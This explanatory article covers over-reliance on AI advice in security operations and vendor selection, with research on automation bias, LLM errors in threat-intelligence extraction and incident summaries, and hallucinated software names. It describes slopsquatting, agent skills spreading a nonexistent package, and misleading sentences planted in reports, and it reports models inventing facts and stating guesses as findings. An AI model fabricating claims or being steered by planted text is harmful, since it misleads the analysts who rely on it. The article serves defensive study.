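# Over-reliance on AI recommendations in security operations and vendor selection, and how to verify them

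## What is over-reliance on AI advice in security work?

Over-reliance on AI advice means accepting wrong advice that a feasible check would have exposed. In computer security, the advice may concern a suspicious login, the next step in containing an intrusion, or which product a company should buy to prevent another. Much of it now comes from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and produce answers by predicting likely continuations. An LLM can recommend nonexistent software in the same confident tone it uses for real products.

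### The work that the advice feeds into

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Some organisations staff their own and others hire one. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of an American supercomputing centre, where analysts watch a dashboard of events from network monitors, system logs and outside lists of hostile addresses. SOCs typically also keep a playbook that sets out how analysts should communicate and escalate alerts.

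Much of the daily work is triage, sorting alerts into those that need action and those that do not. Junior analysts usually take the first look and pass anything serious to senior colleagues. Some alerts need no action even though the software worked correctly. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java will keep flagging a machine where the organisation has knowingly kept an old version because an application depends on it. Only someone who knows the organisation can tell that this alert is harmless.

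To decide what to defend against, analysts also use threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. *Humans and Automation*, a review of automation in SOCs, divides the automated part of this work into four steps. Tools collect raw information, turn it into intelligence, compare the intelligence with the organisation's own alerts, and generate indicators of compromise, such as a file's fingerprint or a hostile address, for detection software to search for.

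Incident response begins when the team believes that an attack is real. Analysts contain it, remove the intruder, restore the systems and work out what happened. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, treats this as part of managing risk across the whole organisation, to reduce both the number of incidents and their impact. At the supercomputing centre, analysts detected about two thirds of successful attacks on the same day, but the investigation afterwards, done mostly by hand, took 53 days on average. Delays like this make an assistant that reads logs and suggests next steps appealing.

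Choosing a vendor normally follows a more deliberate procedure. Boyens, McWhite and Calloway (2026) set out an assessment of technology suppliers that covers foreign ownership, control or influence; provenance; resilience; basic security practices; and the supplier's own suppliers. NIST, which published the guide, presents this as the minimum reasonable research and wants buyers to know the risks before they decide. But CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, observes that acquisition staff tend to understand a purchase's security requirements but often do not assess whether the supplier itself takes security seriously. If an AI system drafts the shortlist, it influences the choice before any assessment begins, because nobody assesses the vendors it left out.

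### Over-reliance, automation bias and the errors that follow

*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behavior, from trust, which is a state of mind. It gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from an LLM despite having the expertise to act differently. An analyst can also rely on an assistant without trusting it, for example by pasting in its answer to save ten minutes.

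The definition requires a "feasible check", so an analyst who could not have obtained the evidence that would have exposed the error was misled but did not over-rely. Ibrahim and colleagues use a somewhat wider definition that also includes delegating a task that a person should have kept.

Automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the other evidence warrants, is a common cause of over-reliance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, which suggests it is not a fixed trait of careless people.

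Suppose an AI assistant reviews a night's alerts and reports that the payroll server is compromised. The server's own logs show only a scheduled backup, but the analyst disconnects the server anyway. This is an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. On the same night, an administrator's account logs in from a country where the company has no staff. The assistant does not flag the login, and the analyst never opens the record. This is an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the analyst made no visible decision for a supervisor to review.

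Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The analyst in the example would do this by blocking a phishing site that the assistant had correctly identified, and by rejecting its advice to block an address that turns out to belong to the company's backup provider. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) says this requires trust calibrated to the aid's actual reliability. An analyst who is generally trusting or generally suspicious of the assistant will not meet that condition.

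Security teams can also rely on AI too little. Human-factors researchers call the neglect of a useful system disuse, and avoiding an algorithm that would have helped is usually called algorithm aversion. Yang and colleagues cite the data breach at the retailer Target, where security software raised correct alerts but the SOC did not heed them and failed to stop the attack in time. A SOC that responds to every AI mistake by ignoring the AI should expect more failures of this kind.

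### How a recommendation fails

An unverified tool is software, a service or a vendor whose identity, origin and claimed performance nobody in the organisation has confirmed independently of the AI that named it. The term describes what the organisation knows, so a good product can still be unverified. Verifying a tool requires an independent check, which uses evidence from sources other than the AI that gave the advice and the party it recommends. Reading the vendor's own website or asking the assistant whether it is sure therefore doesn't count.

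A recommendation can fail when the AI names the wrong thing, when the person accepts it, or when the process lets it through. An invented case shows how these failures connect. Late on a Saturday, an analyst at a hospital is investigating a web server that has been sending data to an unknown address. The SOC's software cannot read the server's log format, so the analyst asks an AI assistant for a utility that can. The assistant replies with a package name, a one-line installation command and a remark that security teams widely use the package. The analyst runs the command on the workstation that holds the evidence.

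The package the AI recommended may not have existed when the model produced its name. The name would then be a hallucination, a fluent AI statement with no basis in fact, and an attacker may since have registered a package under it. The package could also be real but abandoned, or the assistant may have taken it from a web page written to promote it. Other professions have had the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that an LLM had made up.

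Suppose an analyst accepts an AI's advice about a software package without checking the package registry, which shows an unknown publisher, a first release three weeks ago and no link to source code. Two minutes of reading would have revealed these warning signs. Because the analyst had the access and skill to check, this is over-reliance in the strict sense.

Nothing in the process prevents a mistaken command from affecting the evidence. The workstation accepts software from any public source, the analyst's account has full rights on it, and no colleague has to approve an installation during an incident. The process may also have encouraged the mistake, since Ibrahim and colleagues list frictionless interfaces, and organisations that treat AI as authoritative, among the things that signal to users that oversight is unnecessary.

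A malicious package does harm only if all three failures occur, so a correct answer, a registry check or a block on installation would each have prevented the harm. Each failure still needs its own remedy, because training analysts does not stop a model from inventing package names, and a better model does not change what can be installed on the workstation.

In a less obvious version of the case, the package is genuine and contains nothing harmful, but it silently skips any log line it cannot parse, and the intruder's activity is in those lines. The analyst therefore misses it and reports that no patient data left the server. Adopting the wrong tool, an error of commission, has led to an error of omission. A malware scan would not have caught this, so an organisation has to confirm a tool's performance as well as its identity and origin.

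So far the assistant has only given advice, and a person has acted on it. An AI agent, which can run commands by itself, could find a log utility, download it and execute it without anyone reading the name. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes automation, which runs autonomously, from augmentation, which leaves the decision to a human. With an autonomous agent, a person accepts the agent's choice in advance by giving it permission to install software. After that, only a good choice by the agent or the limits set by the process can prevent harm. The agent may also over-rely on other software. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether an LLM that audits code for vulnerabilities puts too much weight on another program's assurances.

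The survey concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous AI decisions in security-critical SOC work. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports that the 720 analysts surveyed favoured handling a task entirely by hand or automating it entirely, and expressed little desire for arrangements in between.

### From cockpits and hospitals to the SOC

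Automation bias entered the research literature through aviation. *Automation*, the psychologist Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. The students knew that the instruments were always correct and that the aid could make mistakes.

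On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students with only instruments missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and only one of them followed none. Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it introduced but led to a larger number of other errors.

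The students who had the aid estimated its reliability at about 81 or 82 per cent, when the true figure was 94. They still followed it when it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate, so warning people that a system makes mistakes may not help much.

Professional pilots behaved in much the same way. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulator trials in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Experimenters reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, and afterwards wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

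Medical researchers later found the same pattern with clinical software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system, with a standard drug reference available. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous prescription in 49 per cent of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8 per cent. When the system failed to flag the dangerous prescription and wrongly flagged a safe drug, students missed the danger in 78 per cent of scenarios and withheld the safe drug in 64 per cent.

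Expertise only partly protects against over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, who believed that an AI product was suggesting ratings for mammograms. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, in 12 of 40 test cases, so these figures do not predict error rates in a clinic.

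Several features of SOC work invite the same behaviour, most plainly the volume of alerts. The supercomputing centre's nine-member SOC faced between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, or roughly 2,700 to 15,000 per member. From 2020 a router handled some of them automatically. Nobody can investigate the rest one by one, so analysts have to rely on some automated ranking.

True attacks are also rare. About one alert in 10,000 at that centre was connected to a successful attack, and people are bad at spotting rare things. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) asked participants to process 300 emails, of which 1, 5 or 20 per cent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. As an automated filter improves, fewer attacks reach the analyst, who becomes more likely to miss the ones that do.

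A reliable assistant may also make over-reliance worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Waiting for an alert is a poor strategy in any case, because network alerts could not have detected four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against the alert records. Their figures come from a single SOC with an unusually open research network, and other centres will differ.

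Lack of time is the weakest part of the explanation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, reports that dependence on automation rose under time pressure in some earlier experiments and fell in others. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complicated cases changed the rate of automation-bias errors. Giving analysts more time may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it is not a proven remedy for over-reliance.

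Security researchers took up the subject late. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, screened 599 articles and kept 48. They found that automation is used mostly to detect and respond to incidents, and warned that more of it raises the risk that analysts stop looking for evidence that supports or contradicts the system's reports. Drawing on the literature, they proposed requirements for SOC tools, including that a tool disclose its past reliability, its confidence in each recommendation and the options it rejected. The review did not measure whether analysts who receive this information make fewer errors. Malamas and Koutras, in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, still describe studies of trust grounded in security operations as limited, so much of what people assume about analysts rests on studies of pilots, medical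 students and radiologists.

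## How often is AI wrong on threat intelligence and incident response?

AI's error rate in security work depends on what analysts ask it to do, and most of their requests are fairly modest.

### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems for attacks. The most common queries, at 31 per cent, were about commands. Typically an analyst pasted in a command and asked what it does. Another 22 per cent asked the model to write or polish text, such as an incident description, and 11 per cent were about scripts, code or search patterns.

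Only about 4 per cent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts use the model to interpret evidence and make the decisions themselves. The figure supports this less than it seems to, because GPT-4's explanations of commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, risks and follow-up actions. An analyst who asked only what a command does could still receive something close to a verdict. The researchers did not measure whether the answers were correct or what the analysts did with them.

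The setup also limited what GPT-4 could get right. It had no access to the internet or the SOC's own systems, and company policy barred analysts from submitting confidential data. It could explain what a command does in general, but it could not take into account that a customer's administrator runs the same command every Monday unless the analyst mentioned it.

One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors. All the analysts were volunteers, and a single analyst sent about 600 of the queries, so habits in other SOCs may differ.

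*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* explains that when real attacks are rare, even a highly accurate classifier produces far too many false alarms. This base-rate problem is a good reason to be careful with verdicts. At the supercomputing centre's rate of about one true alert in 10,000, a model that judges 99 per cent of alerts correctly would probably flag the true one, along with about 100 harmless ones.

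Practitioners describe similar habits to one another. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 posts from three Reddit security forums, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of the 410 posts that mentioned tools, about 60 per cent referred to general-purpose LLMs and 44 per cent to security-specific products. ChatGPT came up in 83 posts and Microsoft's Security Copilot in 40. The posts named 30 security products, half of them only once.

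Triage and incident response dominated the discussion of possible uses. But among posts about tools already in use, 28 per cent were about scripts and database queries, 26 per cent about reports and documentation, 18 per cent about triage and incident response, and 6 per cent about threat analysis. Nath and colleagues suggest that people first adopt LLMs for work they control and can easily check.

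Posts about speed were mostly positive (54 positive, 10 negative), but posts about reliability were mostly negative (3 positive, 55 negative). One poster reported that an LLM had described a piece of malware whose name the poster had made up. Another said that their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. In 20 posts, practitioners reported that they or their employers had evaluated and rejected products such as Security Copilot, mainly because of poor performance and cost. However, a senior analyst said an LLM pipeline had cut triage from about 45 minutes to less than two. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, so these accounts show what practitioners worry about but can't be used to estimate an error rate.

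### Extracting facts from threat reports

Threat reports describe, often at length, how an attacker broke into one or more organisations. Analysts read them to learn who the attackers were, when the campaign began, how they got in, and which software flaws they exploited. Publicly known flaws have a standard identifier, called a CVE number, that security teams use to look up the flaw and find the patch.

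*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports, which averaged 3,009 words and covered 86 attacking groups. It compared the models' answers with a dataset that other researchers had curated by hand. Earlier papers had reported precision of 83 to 89 per cent on threat intelligence work, but their inputs were only 18 to 106 words long.

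Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model finds. Without worked examples in the prompt, the three models scored in these ranges:

| Fact to extract | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking group | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Exploited vulnerabilities (CVE numbers) | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 |
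| Method of attack | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 |

About three in ten of the CVE numbers the models listed were wrong, and the models missed at least one in ten of those they should have found. Mezzi and colleagues attribute this to the way people write threat reports. A report on one campaign often mentions other groups that used the same method, or other flaws the same group exploited years earlier, and the models confused this background with the incident itself.

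The researchers also tried to improve the models by adding worked examples to the prompt and by fine-tuning them (training them further on examples of the task). They conclude that neither helps much, but their results are more mixed. Worked examples raised the precision of CVE numbers for all three models, to between 0.74 and 0.79, but made the group names less accurate. Fine-tuning raised Gemini's precision on attack methods from 0.68 to 0.89 but lowered its recall of CVE numbers from 0.90 to 0.63.

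The models did much worse without a report to read. Mezzi and colleagues gave them a group's name and a short description, then asked for other facts about the group. The models named the right country 70 to 78 per cent of the time but recalled only 6 to 17 per cent of the vulnerabilities the group had exploited. An analyst relies on the same kind of recall when asking a chatbot with no search tool which vulnerabilities a group favours.

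To test consistency, the researchers gave each model the same input ten times, with settings chosen to minimise randomness. The interval they calculated for each score was at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for recall from memory. Mezzi and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle, but the average score varies little. Individual answers can vary more. If one run gets the first report right and the second wrong, and the next run does the reverse, both runs receive the same score, but an analyst who asked about the first report twice would get two different lists of patches to install.

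### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Security teams that don't have time to check every answer could accept the ones the model is confident about. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80 per cent of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

Suppose a model extracts 100 CVE numbers. It assigns 95 per cent confidence to 60 of them, and 42 of those (70 per cent) are correct. It assigns 60 per cent confidence to the other 40, and 22 of those (55 per cent) are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0.05. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of zero.

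The practical damage is in the high-confidence group. A team that accepts those 60 answers unread would expect about three mistakes and get 18.

Mezzi and colleagues could measure calibration only for GPT-4o, because the probabilities behind the other two models' answers were not available. Without worked examples, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.13 for attack methods, 0.16 for group names, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for CVE numbers. Worked examples increased all four errors, including the error for CVE numbers, which rose to 0.35.

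### What newer models still get wrong

All three of those models are now old. In October 2026, *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested two inexpensive recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on the same collection of reports, with GPT-6.1-Sol as a flagship comparison. The models found most of what they should have, with recall between 0.81 and 0.99 for the two cheaper ones. Precision was only 0.03 to 0.34.

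The two sets of scores cannot show whether AI has become better or worse at extraction since 2025, because Qian used a much stricter method. It checked everything a model listed against an answer key that contained only the main group, flaws and methods of each campaign. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 CVE numbers per report, while the key had two at most.

Qian estimates that 65.6 per cent of the extra answers were background mentions, which are real names that appear in the report in connection with something else. Another 19.9 per cent did belong to the incident but were missing from the key, and only 1.2 per cent had no support in the report. Hallucination is therefore a small part of the problem when a model is given the document, and most of the problem is the confusion that Mezzi and colleagues described. Qian based the estimate on a sample of 360 answers, using two LLMs to label them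 and a third to settle disagreements, with no human annotators. The paper is a single-author preprint.

The two cheaper models were still overconfident. Their stated confidence was typically 80 to 90 per cent or more, but only 5 to 32 per cent of their answers were correct under the strict scoring. The scoring exaggerates the gap because it penalises relevant answers that the key leaves out, but this does not account for all the background mentions. GPT-6.1-Sol was overconfident too.

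Asking a model the same question several times is a better way to judge its answers than asking how sure it is. Qian ran each extraction five more times and ranked the answers by how often each one appeared. Of the group names DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted, 32 per cent were correct overall, compared with 50 per cent among the top-ranked 30 per cent of answers. The ranking could help a team decide what to check first, but the top-ranked names still need checking.

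Repeating the question also fails to catch errors when the document contains misleading information. Qian took 45 cases in which a model had been confident and added one sentence attributing the activity to the wrong source. The models changed their answer in at least 95.6 per cent of the cases. Even a sentence marked as unrelated led them to accept a fake vulnerability in up to 26.7 per cent of cases. If five runs use the same misleading document, their agreement is not an independent check.

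Some evaluations published in 2026 tested older models, so they are weaker evidence about current models than their dates suggest. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and two specially trained models on tasks drawn from the daily work of Microsoft's threat-intelligence analysts. The models rarely missed a relevant article during triage but let through too many irrelevant ones. They wrote good accounts of how an attack had happened, but all of them struggled to match the attackers' behaviour to ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review that covers the same test, is more positive about triage and adds that no model produced complex attributions that analysts would accept.

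Many older tests also made models answer from memory, although a deployed assistant can usually look things up. *CTIFoundry* (2026) describes CTIConnect, a benchmark that lets models search public databases of vulnerabilities and attack techniques while they answer 1,859 expert-verified questions. Even this test is simpler than current practice, in which an AI agent decides what to look up next.

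### Summarising and investigating incidents

After an investigation, someone has to write up what happened for managers, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could do this at Google. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each of 50 closed incidents from the investigation notes. Eighteen of Google's security analysts took part, most with more than ten years' experience.

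Analysts preferred a colleague's original summary to the AI's in 61 per cent of 211 side-by-side comparisons. They complained of missing details in the AI's version in 35 per cent of the comparisons and of factual errors in 42 per cent. They gave these reasons in their own words and nobody asked them to list every mistake, so the true rates could be higher.

The omissions are weaker evidence against the model than the factual errors. Analysts praised the AI summary for being more complete 87 times and criticised it for leaving something out 73 times. The prompt had also asked for two or three sentences without technical words, which probably made some omissions unavoidable. Factual errors distinguish AI summaries from human ones more clearly, because analysts mentioned them in human summaries in only 4 per cent of the comparisons.

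Some of the errors were small, such as giving an internal codename as the name of the malware. Others could mislead a reader about what still needed doing. One summary implied that security software had blocked the malware before it ran, when its first stage had run. Another included a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that the owner of an affected project was working to improve security. A third contained a guess about how a secret key had leaked, presented as a finding.

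Kramer and colleagues then asked analysts to turn 75 AI drafts into finished summaries. The analysts corrected at least one fact in 59 per cent of them and changed a median of 27 per cent of the text. In one example, an analyst narrowed the draft's description of a compromised cloud project to a single virtual machine, then added the malware it was running and the weak administrator password that had probably let the attacker in. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but with so few summaries the difference could be due to chance.

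Two analysts who had not taken part earlier preferred the edited summaries to the originals in 77 per cent of 150 comparisons. However, the editors were not handling a live incident, and an analyst at the end of a night shift may correct less.

Newer models are better at the investigation itself. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 LLMs on incident analysis by having an AI agent inspect logs and other evidence with the usual tools. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did significantly better than earlier models, especially on the more complex tasks, but still left a lot of room for improvement. The result held on tasks published after the models' training ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. *SecRespond* (2026) sets a harder task, in which an agent must examine a copy of a compromised machine's disk and write a report on how to detect and repair the damage.

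Good performance in such tests is only indirect evidence of how well AI would perform in a working SOC. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies in the survey of alert screening provide evidence from production or field settings. The others mostly rely on public datasets, simulations or limited data, which lack much of the local context an analyst needs.

### Checking the errors that matter most

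A wrong CVE number in a summary does more harm than an awkward sentence because it can send a team to patch the wrong server. Whether someone can catch the error in time depends largely on whether there is a primary record to check and how long it takes to read.

An invented CVE number is the easiest error to catch, because each genuine number has a public record that names the affected software and takes about a minute to look up. But this check would miss about 99.7 per cent of the wrong numbers in Qian's test, because they did appear in the report. To catch those, the analyst has to read the passage around the number and see whether it concerns this campaign or an older one. The analyst can then check the inventory to see whether the organisation runs the affected software.

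Asking the model to quote its evidence only partly replaces opening the report. Qian found that the quoted evidence closely matched the source text in only 24 to 40 per cent of cases, depending on the model, partly because the models gave the standard name of a technique where the report had described it in ordinary words.

Indicators of compromise are almost as easy to trace. They are exact strings, so a simple script can check whether each one appears in the original report, and an analyst can search the SOC's logs to see whether it has appeared on the organisation's network. Neither search proves that an address is hostile. It may belong to a hosting company that serves thousands of legitimate sites, and the analyst needs to check this before blocking it.

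Wrong attribution is much harder to check because no official register records who carried out an attack. Security companies use different names for the same group and sometimes disagree about who was responsible. An analyst can usually only find out who first made the attribution and on what evidence. Attribution is rarely urgent, since an analyst can disconnect an infected machine without knowing who infected it. It matters more for longer-term planning because, as Mezzi and colleagues note, a state-backed group has different resources from a criminal one and calls for different defences.

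A claim in an AI summary that someone disabled an account can be checked against the incident ticket, which should record the action, and the account system, which shows whether the account is disabled. For a fix the AI recommends, the primary source is the software maker's security advisory for the exact version in use. The advisory can't show whether the fix will break something else on the hospital's web server, so the team still has to test it.

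A missing step is the hardest error to find because it leaves the analyst nothing to look up. If the AI recommends resetting a stolen password but omits the step of removing a second account the intruder created, every step on its list may be correct and the intruder can still get back in. The analyst needs to compare the list with a source other than the AI, such as the SOC's playbook or the server's record of new accounts.

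## Why does AI recommend software and websites that do not exist?

Qian's models invented very little because they had a report to work from. Someone who asks an assistant to recommend a tool usually gives it no document, so unless the assistant searches the web, it has to generate the name from what it learned in training.

### How a model composes a name

An LLM writes a name in pieces of a few letters, choosing each piece because it is likely to follow the text so far. Software names follow conventions, so a string of likely pieces usually looks like a real name. This process does not include checking the name against a package registry, a public catalogue such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) from which developers install software.

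This works well for famous packages, whose exact names appear many times in the training text. An obscure package may appear once or not at all, and then the model fills in a name from common naming patterns. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) divides the plausible things a model could write into valid statements and errors. Package names are hard to sort this way because a sensible but unregistered name looks just like a registered one. The same problem occurs outside software. When asked for the title of a particular dissertation, none of the three popular models tested in the paper gave the correct title or year.

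Sometimes a model blends two real names. The package jscodeshift automatically edits JavaScript code, and react-codemod does the same for programs built with React, a JavaScript toolkit. Eriksen describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* how an LLM combined their names into "react-codeshift", a package that did not exist.

Informal names in the training text can also mislead a model. For example, Python programmers install the image-processing package scikit-image under that name but write "skimage" when using it in code. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that models pick up such names from tutorials and then recommend installing them. This would help explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes, since the companies collect similar public text.

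The user can also supply the wrong name. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models. One request mentioned a nonexistent npm package as though it were real, and 16 of the models treated it as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a worked example, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. An analyst who half remembers a tool's name and asks the assistant about it may therefore get a detailed description of a tool that does not exist.

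### How a repeated mistake becomes an attack

An invented package name is harmless while nobody has registered it, because the installation command fails. But anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. If an attacker publishes a package under the invented name, the same command succeeds and runs the attacker's code. Security researchers often call this form of hallucinated-name squatting "slopsquatting", after typosquatting, an older trick that exploits typing errors.

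The attacker benefits from an invented name only if the AI produces it again. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) describes an experiment by Joseph Spracklen and colleagues at the University of Texas at San Antonio and other universities. They reran 500 prompts that had produced invented packages, ten times each. In 43 per cent of cases, the invented name came back every time.

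The 43 per cent figure covers only prompts that had already produced an invented name, not all prompts. *Package Hallucinations* (2025), a summary of the researchers' work, adds that about 60 per cent of the names reappeared at least once in ten attempts. The rest were one-off errors of little use to an attacker.

Confirming that a package name exists is not enough, because someone may have registered a name that a model made up. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on the user's own computer and used a classifier to flag suspicious recommendations. The classifier flagged 179 of 823, and about half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. The paper describes these as squats or low-quality lookalikes. Some may be neither, since the classifier relied on their registry details and one of them belongs to Mozilla.

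### How often models invent package names

The standard measurement comes from Spracklen and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Some prompts were real questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and an LLM wrote the others from descriptions of popular packages.

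The researchers collected the installation commands in each answer. They also asked the model which packages its code needed and which might help with the original question. They counted any name missing from the registry's master list as invented. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models, which anyone can download and run. Together, the models invented 205,474 different names. According to Socket, a software-security company, GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59 per cent, while two versions of CodeLlama had rates above a third.

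Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026 Churilov put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 answers. The models invented between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they named. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, invented 4.8 per cent, so it no longer lagged behind the commercial ones.

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave a range of 4.6 to 6.1 per cent. The figures fell by about a fifth when he checked each name against the live registries and stopped counting correct code as an error. Even the new figures are little better than the figure for the best commercial model of 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took package names from the code and installation commands and did not ask the models for lists. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so newer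 models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low.

All five models invented the same 104 names, down from 127 in the earlier versions. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of several companies' assistants. Just over half of the 104 differ from a registered package by a single character, so someone skimming the name could easily mistake it for the real one.

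Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight of them and found that 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named were invented. For the smallest Qwen model, the figure across all its output was nearly half. Retrieval, which supplies the model with relevant text before it answers, cut the Python average to 11.5 per cent. Organisations that run a small model on their own machines to keep incident data private may therefore be accepting a much higher rate of invented software.

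Even a low rate of invented names adds up over many suggestions. If 5 per cent of suggested names are invented, the chance that 20 suggestions are all real is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. That leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one invented name.

The calculation assumes that the suggestions are independent, meaning that one invented name does not make another more likely. Real errors tend to cluster, because a model that invents a name for an obscure task may use it again in the next answer. Clustering makes a given set of 20 suggestions less likely to contain any invented name, but a set that contains one is more likely to contain several. Churilov also found that 2.2 to 3.4 per cent of whole answers included at least one invented package. At those rates, the chance that at least one of 20 independent answers includes an invented package is roughly 35 to 50 per cent.

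### What happened to the invented names

Attackers have so far registered few of these names. Of the 2,282 different names that Churilov's models invented, people registered 25 within about six months. One of the 25 carried malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from using the names.

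Churilov's list of 104 shared invented names was public for months by mistake, which let him test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Only one was registered, about the same rate as for names he never published. The test was small and could have detected only a large increase in registrations.

The models also recommended at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, even though the registries had already removed the malicious packages.

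An early experiment showed that people do install packages invented by LLMs. According to Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed several LLMs recommending "huggingface-cli", a slightly wrong name for a real tool. Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it got 30,000 downloads in three months. Far fewer people probably installed it, since automated systems may download the same package repeatedly.

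A model had to generate the name react-codeshift only once for it to spread. In October 2025 someone added 47 AI-written "skills" to a public collection on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. A skill is a text file of instructions that an AI agent loads to do a particular task. At least two of the skills included instructions to run react-codeshift, and Eriksen found no sign that a person had reviewed them.

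Other users copied the collection. By 14 January 2026, when Eriksen registered the name to protect it, 237 repositories (shared project folders) on GitHub mentioned it. Most were direct copies. One user had put the file into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

Eriksen's empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which he attributes to automated copying and security scans, and then one to four a day. He thinks the later downloads came from agents following the skill. Five days of download counts cannot show whether agents or people were responsible, but attempts to install the package did continue. Nobody was harmed, because Eriksen claimed the name before an attacker did.

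### Repositories and agent skills

A GitHub address consists of an owner's name and a project's name. People usually remember the project and forget the owner, so when they ask an assistant to download the project, the assistant has to supply the owner's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models do this.

Spira and colleagues asked each model 100 times for a command to download each of 15 projects. The models gave the wrong owner in 0.9 per cent of cases for five famous projects created between 2013 and 2018, and in 92.4 per cent for ten projects created in 2025 that were popular at the time of the test. The researchers attribute the gap to training data, because most of the newer projects did not exist when the models' training ended. The models filled in a plausible owner, often the project's own name or a well-known company.

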